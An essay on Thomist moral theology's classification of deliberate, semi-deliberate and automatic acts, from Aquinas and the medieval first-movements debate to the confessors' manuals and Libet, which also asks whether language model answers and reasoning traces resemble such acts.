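# Semi-deliberate and automatic acts in Thomist moral theology, and whether AI outputs resemble them

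## Human acts, acts without deliberation, and how a language model answers

Thomist moral theology is the tradition of Catholic moral thought that follows Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), a Dominican friar whose main work is the *Summa Theologiae*. Writers in this tradition classify what people do by how much reason and will it involves. The range runs from acts that a person has weighed and chosen to digestion, the heartbeat and small, unnoticed movements of the hand. Semi-deliberate acts, done with only partial attention or incomplete consent, fall in between. Theologians studied them carefully because a confessor had to know how responsible a penitent was for what he had done.

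Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a similar problem of classification. A model can answer a question at once, fluently and often correctly, with no visible working. Is this more like choosing, or more like stroking one's beard while thinking about something else, which is Aquinas's example of an act without deliberation? Many models can also write out some working before they answer. This at least looks like deliberation, but whether it brings the answer any closer to choice is a separate question.

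### The beard and the deliberate will

Aquinas wrote the *Summa* as a series of articles, each on a single disputed point. An article opens with objections to the view he means to defend, then gives his answer, then replies to the objections. In the first article of *Man’s Ultimate End*, the question that opens his treatment of human conduct, he asks whether a man acts for the sake of an end, meaning a goal or good he is after.

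Aquinas answers yes, but only for actions "properly called human," which proceed from a deliberate act of willing. He reasons that human beings differ from other animals in being masters of their own acts through reason and will. He calls other acts "acts of a man," since a man does them, but they do not belong to him as a human being. He concludes that every human act is for an end, because every human act comes from the will, and the object of the will is always some end or good.

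Later textbooks kept the distinction almost unchanged. *Handbook of Moral Theology* (Prümmer, Shelton and Nolan, 1957), a Dominican manual in English translation, gives three definitions of a human act and treats them as essentially the same: an act from the deliberate will, an act from the knowledge of the intellect and the impulse of the will, and an act of which man himself is the master. It excludes nutrition, the pulse, what people do under hypnosis, and movements forced on someone by outside violence.

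In the third objection of Aquinas's article, the objector argues that not everything a man does is for an end. A man seems to act for an end when he deliberates, but he does many things without deliberating, and some without any thought at all, as when he shifts a foot or "strokes his beard" with his mind on something else. Aquinas agrees that this happens, but replies that such movements are not properly human acts, because they do not proceed from the deliberation of reason. They have "a sort of imagined end" (*finem imaginatum*), but no end that reason has set beforehand.

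In the older Dominican translation of that reply, in *Of Man's Last End*, the movement has an "imaginary" end, which in modern English suggests that there is no end. "Imagined" is probably the better reading, because Aquinas returns to the beard in article 9 of *Of The Good And Evil Of Human Acts, In General* and traces the movement to "some act of the imagination". Something prompts the man to move his hand to his chin, perhaps a faint itch or the mere idea of the gesture. The movement has a direction, but it lacks a reason that the man has considered and made his own.

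In that later article, Aquinas also settles the moral standing of such movements by asking whether any individual action can be morally indifferent. He holds that some kinds of action are indifferent, such as picking up a straw from the ground or walking in the fields. But a person who deliberately picks up a straw does it for some purpose, and that purpose either suits right reason or does not, so every individual act that proceeds from deliberate reason is good or bad. Absent-minded beard-stroking is indifferent only because it stands "apart from the genus of moral actions" and so, like a sneeze, is not open to praise or blame.

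### What goes into a human act

"Voluntary" is the broadest of the terms that recur in every Thomist discussion of these cases. In *Whether there is anything voluntary in human acts?* Aquinas requires that a voluntary act have its source within the agent and that the agent have some knowledge of the end. A woman who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water meets both conditions, since she moves herself and knows what she is going for. A falling stone meets only the first. In Aquinas's physics it falls by a principle inside it, but it doesn't know where it is going, so he holds that something else has imprinted the direction on it. His example in *Man's Ultimate End* is an arrow, which tends toward the target because an archer aimed it.

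In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* Aquinas distinguishes perfect from imperfect knowledge of an end, and he attributes only the imperfect kind to animals. An animal perceives the thing it wants but does not grasp it as an end or see how a step would serve as a means to it, so it moves toward it at once. Aquinas calls this the imperfect voluntary. A human being can deliberate about the end and the means, then pursue the end or not. Only this perfect form of the voluntary deserves praise or blame.

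Deliberation, which older translators call counsel, is reason's inquiry into what to do. Aquinas explains in *Deliberating or Taking Counsel, Which Precedes Choosing* that people need it because actions deal with particular and changeable circumstances, where the right course is often uncertain. A person deliberating takes some end for granted and looks for the means, working backwards from the end to the first step they can take now. John Elmendorf, paraphrasing Aquinas in *Elements of Moral Theology*, gives the example of someone who wants to be cured of a disease, reflects on how to bring that about, and so finds the means and chooses them. F. J. Hunnefeld, in the encyclopedia entry *Deliberation and Morality*, also includes weighing the good and evil in the options. Deliberation ends when reason judges what to do, and the will then chooses one particular means in line with that judgment.

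Consent is the will's acceptance of something that the person has noticed or considered. In the strict sense used in the *Summa Prima Secundae*, it applies to the means that deliberation has identified. Someone who has to get across town may find both taking the bus and walking acceptable, and so consent to both, then choose to walk because she prefers it. If only one option is acceptable, consent and choice are the same act described in two ways. Aquinas denies that animals consent, because an animal does not command the movement of its appetite. He compares this to a stick, which can touch a stone but can be applied to the stone only by someone with the power to move the stick. A man in a passion ordinarily does command the movement of his appetite, because he is able not to follow the passion.

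Advertence is the mind's attention to what one is doing, or to some circumstance that matters morally. In *Advertence*, Nealy gives the example of a Catholic who knows that he must abstain from meat on Fridays but eats it without noticing that it is Friday. Advertence can be more or less clear, and Nealy classes its absence as a kind of ignorance at the moment of acting, which affects responsibility as other ignorance does.

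The sensitive appetite is the power of desire and emotion that follows sense and imagination. Its emotions start before reason has judged, and the theologians' "first movements" are stirrings of this kind. In human beings, however, these emotions can obey reason. For example, a colleague's remark stings and makes someone angry, but the anger eases when he reflects that the colleague meant no harm. The will also normally governs whether a person acts on an emotion. A sheep that fears a wolf runs straight away, whereas a frightened man normally runs only if he wills to.

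### Does every human act need an inquiry?

Aquinas does not class every act done without conscious deliberation with absent-mindedly rubbing one's beard. In *Deliberating or Taking Counsel, Which Precedes Choosing*, he replies to an objector that reason judges obvious matters immediately, without inquiry, and that choice needs the judgment more than the inquiry. Habitual and skilled acts are the usual cases. He also says that a man is master of his actions because he *can* deliberate about them. Reason that deliberates is open to opposite courses, so the will can incline to either.

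Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange, a twentieth-century Dominican, goes further in *Human Acts*, arguing that a free act need not follow step-by-step deliberation, since it may come from a special inspiration of the Holy Ghost which the will consents to follow. Germain Grisez, a Catholic moral philosopher who often criticized the manuals, finds fault with the distinction itself. In *Christian Moral Principles* he grants that it points in the right direction but objects that it leaves out spontaneous acts.

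Grisez has a point that the two-way division on its own gives little help with a quick, warm reply to a friend. But Aquinas's fuller account is fairly definite about speed. A fast act can be a human act if it rests on a judgment of reason and the person could have stopped to think. The speed of a language model's answer therefore proves very little by itself. The relevant questions would be whether anything in the model functions as judgment, and whether anything in it could have gone the other way for a reason.

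### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. From the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a very high probability and "cheese" a very low one. A simple rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the calculation again on the slightly longer text, and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end. If *q* is the user's question and *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of single steps:

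P(answer | *q*) = P(*x*₁ | *q*) × P(*x*₂ | *q*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Normally, a token stays once the program has added it, so a model that has begun badly can correct itself only by writing more.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it calculates. Developers first have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch they adjust the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. They then train it on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. This later stage gives a chatbot its manner, its tendency to refuse some requests and, in many recent models, its way of working through a problem. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so only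 the text of the conversation and the random selection of tokens vary from one answer to the next.

In a direct answer, the model begins its reply immediately after reading the question. Suppose a user gives a train timetable and asks whether the 7:40 will get her to a meeting at 9:15. A direct answer may begin with "Yes", and the model calculates that first token from her question alone. With a reasoning trace, the model first writes out that the train takes 70 minutes and arrives at 8:50, and that a half-hour walk would get her to the meeting at 9:20, which is too late. It then calculates its answer from both the question and this working. The trace allows many more rounds of calculation before the reply begins, and later rounds can use the intermediate results it contains. Even so, the answer may not depend on what the trace says.

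A model generates the reasoning trace and the reply by the same token-by-token process. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, points them to a count of how many of their billed output tokens were internal reasoning. A model can also produce such reasoning partway through a task, for example after receiving a search result and before taking its next step.

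### Who switches the reasoning on

In 2026, whether a language model reasons before it answers depends on the model and its settings. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, lists the options for several providers. OpenAI's models take a named level of effort, with medium as the default, and from GPT-5.6 onward the scale runs from "none" to "max". Google's Gemini 2.5 takes a number of tokens, where zero turns reasoning off and the default of minus one lets the amount vary. Gemini 3 takes a level from minimal to high.

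Anthropic now leaves much of the decision about when to reason, and how much, to the model. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a mode in which reasoning is optional and Claude decides whether to reason first, and how much, by assessing the complexity of each request. At the default effort level, which is high, it almost always reasons first. Developers can influence this by lowering the effort level. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude may skip reasoning for simple queries at medium effort, and that at low effort it skips reasoning for simple tasks where speed matters most. Developers can't turn reasoning off on some models. Amazon Web Services' *Adaptive thinking* says that a request to disable it returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 still accept one.

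So a model may answer directly because a developer ruled out reasoning, or because its own processing of the question led to none. The difference matters somewhat on Aquinas's account, where deliberation does not start by itself, since a person deliberates about means because he already wills the end. Alfred Freddoso, a philosopher at Notre Dame and a translator of the *Summa*, gives the example in his course notes, *Treatise on Action*, of someone who wills to deliberate about how to get to Boston. An effort setting plainly reflects someone else's will. Adaptive reasoning is harder to classify, since the model allocates the reasoning but training shaped how it does so.

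Three answers to the opening question are plausible enough to consider. First, a direct answer may resemble an automatic or semi-deliberate act, because it is fluent and suited to a purpose even though no inquiry came before it. Second, a model's output may not be an act at all in the Thomist sense, because a model has no will and no knowledge of an end. In that case, anything voluntary about the output belongs to the people who build, configure and use the system. Third, if a reasoning trace actually shapes the answer, it may bring that answer closer to choice, because the model works through alternatives before settling on one.

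## Sudden and half-deliberate acts, from the medieval debate to the confessors' manuals

Medieval theologians argued for more than a century about whether people sin when they feel a flash of desire, anger or vanity before they have had time to think. They called these flashes the "first movements" of the sensitive appetite and took them to be an effect of original sin, the damage to human nature that everyone inherits from Adam's fall. A first movement is disorderly because it inclines a person toward something that reason would reject, but no one decides to have it.

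Medieval theologians distinguished two grades of sin, mortal and venial. Kiblinger (2022) explains in *What I Have Done and What I Have Failed to Do*, a thesis on responsibility for serious sin, that Aquinas uses "mortal" as a metaphor drawn from the death of the body. A mortal sin destroys charity, the love that joins a person to God, and the sinner cannot restore it by his own power. A venial sin is a lesser disorder that leaves charity in place. The dispute over first movements was mostly about whether they are venial sins or not sins at all.

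### Peter Lombard's "very light" sin

Peter Lombard, who taught in Paris in the twelfth century, wrote the *Sentences*, which became the standard theology textbook. Later theologians therefore had to deal with what he said there on the subject, though other medieval writers had discussed it before him. Dugandzic (2016) traces the debate from Lombard to Aquinas in *The First Movements of the Sensitive Appetite*.

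Lombard began with an allegory that Augustine had drawn from the story of Eden. The serpent stands for the sensitive appetite. Eve stands for lower reason, which deals with bodily and changeable things, and Adam for higher reason, which considers eternal ones. When Eve alone eats the fruit, a person enjoys the thought of a forbidden act but goes no further. When Adam eats too, the person commits the act. Augustine placed sin in the consent of Eve or Adam, and he thought enjoying the thought was less serious than committing the act.

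Lombard added that enjoying the thought is venial if the person quickly drives it away, but mortal if he dwells on it with pleasure. He also found a sin in the serpent's part of the story, where Augustine's passage has none. If the enticement remains a mere movement of sense, he wrote, the sin is venial "and even very light."

Hugh of St-Cher and Roland of Cremona, two early Dominicans, rejected this. They argued that every sin is voluntary and a first movement is not, so a first movement is not a sin. Roland treated first movements as temptations and held that a temptation without consent is not voluntary. Other theologians, among them Aquinas's teacher Albert the Great, defended Lombard because they thought that contradicting him meant contradicting Augustine. On Dugandzic's reading, this worry was unfounded, because Augustine does not call the bare movement sinful in the passage Lombard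 was using.

### Simon of Tournai and William of Auxerre

A third group looked for a middle position by dividing first movements into innocent ones, called *primo primi* ("first first"), and sinful ones, called *secundo primi* ("second first"). Two theologians, however, used these names for different distinctions.

Simon of Tournai judged guilt by the stage a temptation had reached. His example is a stirring of the flesh. At first a person feels it without pleasure and is not guilty, though Simon calls the experience a fault in human nature and a punishment for original sin. The person ought to suppress it at this point. If he doesn't, and it begins to please him, he sins venially even if he has no intention of acting. If he consents to the pleasure, he sins mortally.

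William of Auxerre judged a movement of desire by its source. He thought that human beings have an animal power of desire, which moves by natural necessity, and a human one, which the will can influence. Hunger belongs to the animal power, because a person gets hungry without having to perceive or think of anything. But William describes a glutton who has eaten his fill and is miserable because he still wants another tasty morsel. The glutton's body doesn't need food, so William attributes this longing to the human power and counts it as a sin. He says the same of sexual desire, because he thinks it follows from perceiving someone, and people have some control over what they look at and think about.

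The two tests can give different results for the same desire to eat, because Simon's depends on whether the desire has begun to please and William's depends on what caused it.

William's test is demanding. He admits that the will's control over perception is incomplete and that people are sometimes taken by surprise. Even then, he says, the person could have avoided the movement by thinking about God and repenting of his sins. The same is true of almost any lapse, and no one can keep up such thoughts all day. According to Dugandzic, William holds that first movements are avoidable in general, although not in particular, and that this small degree of voluntariness is enough for a small sin.

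### Aquinas's rule: each one, but not all

Aquinas used the distinction in his disputed questions *On Evil* (*De malo*, question 7, article 6, reply to objection 8). He says that the sensitive appetite can start to move in two ways. The movement may come from the condition of the body, which reason does not command. This is what "some" call a first first movement, and it is no sin. Or the movement may come from an apprehension, meaning something the person has perceived, remembered or imagined. Reason has some command over apprehension, so an illicit movement that starts this way is a sin.

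A man who has eaten nothing since dawn will be hungry whatever he thinks about. If he has just finished lunch and a cake in a shop window makes him greedy for more, his desire depends on looking at the cake, and he could look at something else.

In question 74, article 3, of *The Summa Theologica* (1947, in the Dominican translation), Aquinas adds that reason can avoid each movement of this kind but cannot avoid all of them in this life. In his example, a man turns his thoughts to science to escape sexual desire, then feels a rush of vanity about how much he knows. He could have avoided the vanity too if he had sensed it coming, but he might then have missed some other movement. For a sin to be voluntary, Aquinas requires only that the person could have avoided that particular movement. His position reverses William's formula, in which the movements were avoidable in general but not in particular.

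The control Aquinas has in mind is indirect. In *Question Twenty-Five* of his disputed questions *On Truth*, he says that reason can present the same food as delicious or as deadly, and that the appetite will respond differently. So a person can't simply order a craving to stop, but he can change what it responds to. Aquinas compares reason's control over acting on the craving to that of a general whose army does not advance without his command.

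Dugandzic argues that Aquinas took his distinction from William, not Simon, because Aquinas sorts the movements by what causes them and does not mention a later stage at which pleasure begins. But Aquinas replaces William's two powers of desire with a single sensitive appetite, which can respond to different kinds of apprehension. People and animals both desire food and drink because these suit an animal's nature. People also desire things they have come to regard as good beyond what nature requires, such as money or ornate clothing. Desires of the second kind depend on imagination and similar inner powers, which reason can influence.

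Part of this is reconstruction, since Aquinas gives few details about the simpler, animal kind of apprehension. Dugandzic also raises a difficulty with William's account, which is that feeling hungry already seems to be a kind of perception. He answers that William means perception that includes some evaluation of the thing perceived. If so, what matters is whether the person has, however quickly, taken something *as* attractive or offensive.

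### Why an undeliberated act is "not perfectly" human

An objector in question 74 quotes Aristotle's remark that we seem to do ourselves only what we do with deliberation. A movement that comes before deliberation would then not be the man's own act, and he could not be blamed for it. Aquinas partly agrees. A man who acts without deliberation does not act "perfectly", meaning completely, because reason, the principal part of him, contributes nothing. His act is therefore not completely a human act, and it can't be a complete act of virtue or a complete sin. It can still be an incomplete one, and for Aquinas an incomplete sin is a venial sin.

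In *Question Twenty-Five* he bases this on how far an act is in our power. Acts that the will performs or commands are completely in our power and so completely moral. A movement of the sensitive appetite is only partly in our power, since it can obey reason but starts before reason has judged. It is therefore incompletely moral.

Aquinas does not locate sin in the hand, although the hand also obeys reason. He compares the parts of the body to a slave, who is moved but moves no one. The appetites are more like free people under a government, since they act as well as being acted upon. They can follow reason or resist it, so they share a little of the responsibility that belongs mainly to the will.

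Aquinas says in the same question that when a movement comes before the judgment of reason, there is no consent of any kind, not even the "interpretative" consent that one might read into a failure to prevent it. The movement still counts as a sin, simply because the appetite is *able* to be subject to reason. The case of the insult below depends on this strong claim.

He also explains that such a movement is never a mortal sin, because mortal sin turns a person away from his final end, and only reason can direct anything to an end or away from it. By itself, the appetite can only incline a person toward a mortal sin.

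The result is a class of acts between choice and absent-minded movements such as stroking one's beard. Aquinas places the absent-minded movements outside morality altogether, but not a flash of vanity, though a person deliberates about neither. The difference is probably that the vanity goes against an order that reason should have kept in the appetite, and stroking a beard does not.

Aquinas holds that incomplete sins can occur in reason itself as well as in the sensitive appetite. In question 74, article 10, he considers a believer to whom it suddenly occurs that the resurrection of the dead is naturally impossible, and who rejects the doctrine before he has time to recall that God has revealed it. Unbelief is a mortal kind of sin, but Aquinas says that this sudden movement is only venial. If the man still rejects the doctrine after deliberating, the sin is mortal. In question 88, article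 6, Aquinas states the general principle that a sin that is mortal in kind can become venial when the act is sudden, because it lacks deliberate reason.

### Henry of Ghent's surreptitious consent

Henry of Ghent taught theology in Paris in the generation after Aquinas. In *Question 32*, on whether first motions are sins, he sets out fourteen steps from the first stirring of the flesh to dying unrepentant. The first three take place in the body and the sensitive appetite. In the next three, the will begins to share the pleasure, moves further into it, and then consents to pursuing it. Henry calls this consent "surreptitious" because the will gives it before reason has judged. The will moves here by its nature and not by free choice, and Henry counts the consent as a venial sin, whether it is to a pleasure or to a deed.

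A customer who sees a wallet left on a shop counter may be pleased and inclined to pocket it before he thinks "that would be stealing." Henry considers this more than a stirring of appetite, since the man's will has gone along with it, but less than a decision.

Henry places interpretative consent at the seventh step, where pleasure absorbs a person so completely that he doesn't consider what he is doing, even though he has time to. Henry calls this the lowest grade of mortal sin. If the customer enjoys the idea for several minutes and deliberately avoids considering what he is doing, he can no longer excuse himself by saying it happened too fast.

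Henry rejects the rule that a person is guilty of movements that stay in the body and the sensitive appetite because he could have stopped each one. Henry argues that the rule can't mean each one in particular, because several movements may arise together and the will can't attend to them all. If it means that the person could have stopped any one of them, but only one, then the others were not in his power and he is not guilty of those. Nor is he guilty of the one he stopped. He sins only if he fails to stop the one he could have stopped.

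A babysitter with three toddlers is in a similar position. She could catch any one who ran for the road, but not all three if they ran in different directions. It would be unfair to blame her for the two she missed because she could have caught either one.

I think Henry's objection succeeds when the movements arise at the same moment. It is weaker when they come one after another, as in Aquinas's example of the man who turns to science, although that man too was using his attention to deal with something else. Henry concludes that in baptized people these bodily movements remain disordered but carry no guilt, which moves the lower limit of sin from the sensitive appetite up to the will.

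### How the manuals measured attention and consent

The Council of Trent (1545–1563) declared that Catholics must confess every mortal sin to a priest, including hidden sins of thought and desire. A penitent therefore had to know whether an angry wish or a lingering fantasy had been mortal, which made degrees of attention and consent a practical matter.

Hermann Busembaum, a seventeenth-century Jesuit, wrote a formula for mortal sin that became standard. The formula requires full advertence and deliberation in the intellect, perfect consent in the will, and grave matter, which means a serious kind of wrong. If any is lacking, an otherwise mortal sin becomes venial. Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), the Catholic Church's patron of moral theologians, quoted the formula in his *Theologia moralis*.

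Kiblinger points out that Aquinas usually calls the whole act imperfect, while Busembaum and his successors apply the word to parts of it, as in "imperfect deliberation" or "imperfect consent". The later approach is easier to use in a confessional because a priest can ask separately what the penitent noticed and what he accepted. *Moral Theology* (1958), by the American Dominicans McHugh and Callan, divides the subject this way, with separate headings for the knowledge a human act requires, the consent it requires, and the obstacles to consent.

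Advertence can be incomplete in more than one way. A woman telling a funny story at dinner may know full well that she is telling it but be only dimly aware that it will embarrass her friend. Liguori held that she needs some awareness of the moral side of her act before it can count against her, because knowing what she is doing does not by itself lead her to ask whether it is wrong. He took from the Jesuit Francisco Suárez the related point that the will does not seek knowledge unless some thought prompts it to. On consent, Liguori distinguished accepting a temptation, resisting it, and doing neither.

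Prümmer and colleagues combine these degrees with the old names for first movements:

- *Primo-primi* acts happen so quickly that they come before any use of reason and will. They are not human acts.
- *Secundo-primi* acts are human acts, but less perfect ones, because the person's attention is incomplete.
- *Secundo-secundi* acts are fully human. Other manuals simply call them deliberate.

The handbook also lists five situations in which a confessor can treat a penitent's advertence and consent as imperfect. The penitent may have been half asleep or half drunk, not in full possession of himself because of a sudden and violent passion, or suffering from a pathological state such as mania or a phobia. He may be able to say truthfully and with certainty that he would never have done it if he had thought about it seriously beforehand. Or his devout conscience may have made him upset and sorry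 as soon as the temptation came.

The half-asleep penitent appeals to his condition at the time, but the claim that he would never have done it after serious thought rests on his character and his own account of himself. That claim is easy to abuse, which is presumably why the handbook requires the penitent to be truthful and certain. Confessors also considered conduct. If a man could easily have carried out an evil wish and did not, they had some reason to think he had never fully consented to it.

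In this scheme, culpability depends mainly on attention. Prümmer and colleagues presume full consent when there was full advertence and no outside violence. Fear and passion reduce consent, but they don't prevent a mortal sin unless they also cloud attention. If the confessor still can't decide after careful questions, he is to leave the matter to God's judgment and warn the penitent about the future.

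### Sudden anger at an unexpected insult

At a dinner party, one guest unexpectedly calls another a liar in front of everyone. The insulted man's face goes hot, and he is furious before he has thought anything.

This is the handbook's own example of a *primo-primi* act. The anger comes before the use of reason and will, so it is not a human act and the man is not responsible for it. A few seconds later he half notices how angry he is and begins to enjoy imagining the other guest's humiliation. That would be a *secundo-primi* act, a human act done with incomplete attention and so at most a venial sin. Then he realizes what he is doing, sees that it is wrong, and decides to tell a lie that will get the guest fired. He is now acting deliberately, and since the harm is grave, the sin is mortal.

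Aquinas's account of the later stages would be much the same, but his test seems to give a different answer about the first flash. An apprehension set it off, because the man heard the words and took them as an attack on his honor. The same sounds in a language he didn't know would have left him calm. In *Question Twenty-Five*, Aquinas says that reason has no control over a bodily constitution that makes a man prone to anger, but that the actual "boiling of the blood around the heart" depends on the imagination and is therefore subject to reason. He also says that anger involves a sort of reasoning, because it compares the insult with the revenge. So the flash is not a first first movement in his sense. If it is disorderly, for example because it is out of proportion to the offense, it is a venial sin.

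Part of the conflict comes from a change in what "first first movement" means. For Aquinas, such a movement starts in the condition of the body. For Prümmer and colleagues, a *primo-primi* act is too quick for reason and will. Irritability caused by a fever could fit both definitions, but anger at an insult fits only the second. The manual sorts movements by how far they have developed, so in this respect it is closer to Simon of Tournai than to the tradition Aquinas followed, although its criterion is attention and Simon's was pleasure.

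The disagreement is over what it means that the man could have avoided his anger. It may mean that reason is able to govern anger in general, or that he had enough warning to govern it on this occasion. A driver with good brakes is able to stop, but he has no opportunity to if a child runs out a meter in front of the car. Aquinas's claim that a movement is sinful because the appetite *can* be subject to reason relies on the general ability, whereas the handbook requires that reason and will actually had a chance to act.

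Aquinas is not entirely consistent on this. In question 74 he says a man can check a disorderly movement *if* he senses it coming, and Dugandzic cites another passage of the *Summa* in which reason can prevent sudden movements when it foresees them but not always otherwise. No one foresees an unexpected insult. If foresight is a condition of blame, the man at the dinner could not have avoided this flash, and Aquinas's own rule should excuse him. I find this verdict more plausible, but it requires giving up the stronger claim in *Question Twenty-Five*.

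The difference has little effect on confession, since neither side thinks the flash of anger is a mortal sin and Trent's rule covers only mortal sins. It matters more to the question of whether the anger is the man's own act. On the stricter reading of Aquinas it is partly his, while the manual treats it as something that happens to him until he notices it.

Suppose instead that he knows the other guest insults him at every dinner. He has had time to prepare himself but has not bothered. Aquinas could now blame him for the flash itself, because he foresaw it and could have turned his mind to something else. A follower of Liguori would probably say that the flash still came too quickly to be a free act but was voluntary in its cause, and that the fault lay in his earlier neglect.

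## Habitual and skilled acts done without deliberation

A woman signing for a parcel does not consider how to form each letter of her name, and she may be talking to the courier as she signs. But she knows what she is doing, and she would stop if she saw that the parcel was for a neighbor. Her signature involves no more deliberation than a flash of anger does, but the anger is a first movement, which comes before any judgment of reason. The woman has already judged and has nothing left to inquire into.

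### The writer and the harpist

In article 4 of *Deliberating or Taking Counsel, Which Precedes Choosing*, Aquinas describes two situations in which reason needs no inquiry because nothing is in doubt. The first is when an art has set ways of working. A writer, for example, does not deliberate about how to form the letters, because the art of writing settles it. The second is when it hardly matters which way a person does something, as when she takes one of two identical mugs from a shelf.

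Aquinas holds that arts involving conjecture, such as medicine and business, require deliberation. A doctor may know her art as well as a scribe knows his, but her patients differ, so she still has to deliberate. A single task can include acts that need deliberation and acts that don't. Someone writing a condolence note forms the letters without thinking but chooses the words carefully.

Aristotle claimed more broadly that art does not deliberate. *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness* (Sattler and Coope, 2021) calls this puzzling, since some craftsmen obviously need to deliberate. In his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, Aquinas explains that a craftsman deliberates only insofar as he falls short of the art's certainty. Even then, he stops deliberating once he has found the right principle and begins to carry it out. A harpist who deliberated over every chord, for example,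 would look like a complete beginner.

In *On the Principles of Nature*, Aquinas credits the example of the harpist to the Persian philosopher Avicenna and adds that stopping to deliberate would put delays between the notes and spoil the music.

In both works Aquinas is arguing about nature. If even a voluntary agent sometimes acts without deliberating, a natural agent such as fire can also tend toward an end without deliberating. But this makes the harpist look rather like the fire, which raises the question of why her playing is voluntary and the fire's heating is not.

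Aquinas holds that a natural agent's actions are determined, while a voluntary agent can act for opposed ends and so has to know the end it is acting for. Fire can only heat, but a harpist could play something else, play badly on purpose, or stop. Her chords are settled only because she decided to play this piece, and that decision continues to direct her fingers when she is no longer thinking about it. Theologians call an intention that persists in this way a virtual intention.

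Aquinas applies a similar test to animals in his commentary on the *Physics*. Spiders and swallows do such well-adapted work that some people wondered whether they act by intellect. Aquinas thinks they don't, because every spider makes its web in the same way, whereas builders make different houses. The differences between houses point to intellect because a builder judges the form of the house and can change it for a reason. Variety alone would prove little, since dice also give varied results.

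Aquinas also points out that a grammarian sometimes writes incorrectly and a doctor sometimes prescribes the wrong drink. He takes such mistakes as a sign that art acts for an end, because if every result were equally good, nothing would count as an error. A slip of the pen is therefore a failure to do what the writer was trying to do, whereas it is hard to see what would count as a slip in absently stroking one's beard.

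### Habits and routines

Thomists attribute the harpist's readiness to a habit (*habitus*), a stable disposition of a power to act well or badly. Courage, stinginess and knowledge of a subject are all habits in this sense. In *Of The Cause Of Sin, On The Part Of The Sensitive Appetite*, Aquinas mentions a man who knows geometry but is not thinking about it. He still has the knowledge and can use it at any moment.

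"Habit" is a misleading translation of *habitus*. As *Christian Moral Principles* explains, the Latin term covers the whole range of dispositions, so a virtue is a kind of *habitus* but not a "habit" in the ordinary English sense. The Dominican theologian Servais Pinckaers called a 1960 essay "Virtue Is Quite Different from a Habit", a title that Patheos' *Virtue ≠ Habit, or What Ockham Gets Wrong About Freedom* cites with approval. According to *The Definition of Virtue*, Pinckaers worried that modern readers would take a habit for an animal reflex or conditioning. Murillo (2021), in *Virtue, Habit and Neuroscience*, finds the same problem in brain science, where "habit" usually means automatic, routine behavior.

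Lex Christianorum's *Virtue as Habitus* (2011) quotes the philosopher Yves Simon as saying that an act done purely out of habit, in the modern sense, is neither free nor voluntary: "Habit excludes choice as well as intention." For example, someone who has changed jobs finds himself driving to his old office on Monday morning. He didn't choose to go there, and the route no longer serves his purposes.

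A *habitus* can lead to different acts as circumstances change. St. Paul Center's *Reclaiming the Excellence of Virtue* gives the example of justice toward an employee. What an employer owes depends on the employee's age, health and time with the company, and on the value of the currency. An employer who has paid the same wage for twenty years because he always has is following a routine, whereas a just employer will notice that prices have doubled.

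A *habitus* also leaves a person free not to use it. Aquinas says that a habit in the soul does not produce its act by necessity (*Prima Secundae*, q. 71, a. 4). A person uses it when he wills, and he can even act against it. Someone fluent in French answers a French question without working out the grammar or searching for words, but she can also answer in English or say nothing.

The distinction is less clear in practice. A literate adult who looks at a stop sign can't help reading it, although she once had to work to learn to read. Many habits probably contain small automatic routines like this. The reader can still decide whether to open a novel and when to put it down, so the freedom Aquinas describes applies to the activity as a whole, even if not to every part of it.

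### De Haan on Libet's experiments

If a skilled act can be voluntary without prior deliberation, it may be a mistake to look for a decision in the half second before a movement. De Haan (2024) makes this argument in *Freeing the Will from Neurophilosophy* against a series of experiments that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet began publishing in 1983.

Libet's subjects watched a spot revolving on a clock face. After one full revolution, they flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. Libet told them not to plan the movement but to let the urge "appear on its own". Electrodes recorded when a build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential began and when the forearm muscle fired. Afterward, the subjects reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

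The readiness potential came about 550 milliseconds before the muscle fired, while the subjects reported noticing the wish to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts even a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. He thought conscious will could still veto the movement, and he said that his results did not rule out conscious control of acts that follow deliberation. The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further and called the experience of consciously willing our actions an illusion. In a later experiment, brain activity predicted which of two buttons a subject would press, up to ten seconds before the subject was aware of an urge to press it.

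De Haan objects that these experiments assume a theory Thomists reject, on which a movement is voluntary because a conscious intention came first and caused it. He holds that a movement is voluntary because the person has rational control over starting, continuing and stopping it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter Hacker, a speaker utters every word of a sentence voluntarily, but it would be ridiculous to suppose that she consciously performs an act of will before each one.

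Requiring deliberation before every voluntary act, such as speaking, also leads to a regress. Deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily, so they would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end.

De Haan judges whether an act is intentional by a test from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, not by whether the person deliberated first. An act passes if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and to expect a reason, even one they had not rehearsed. In the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's version, the person must act as someone who had deliberated would have acted, and must be able to give the reasoning truthfully if asked. MacIntyre adds that people acquire this ability only by deliberating explicitly often enough. A driver who swerves and says "there was a dog in the road" passes the test. A reason made up afterward does not count, because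 it did not move the person to act.

De Haan disagrees with philosophers who hold that quick, automatic acts merely inherit their freedom from a few earlier choices. He thinks this view makes free action far too rare. People are responsible for all the lies they tell, including unplanned ones.

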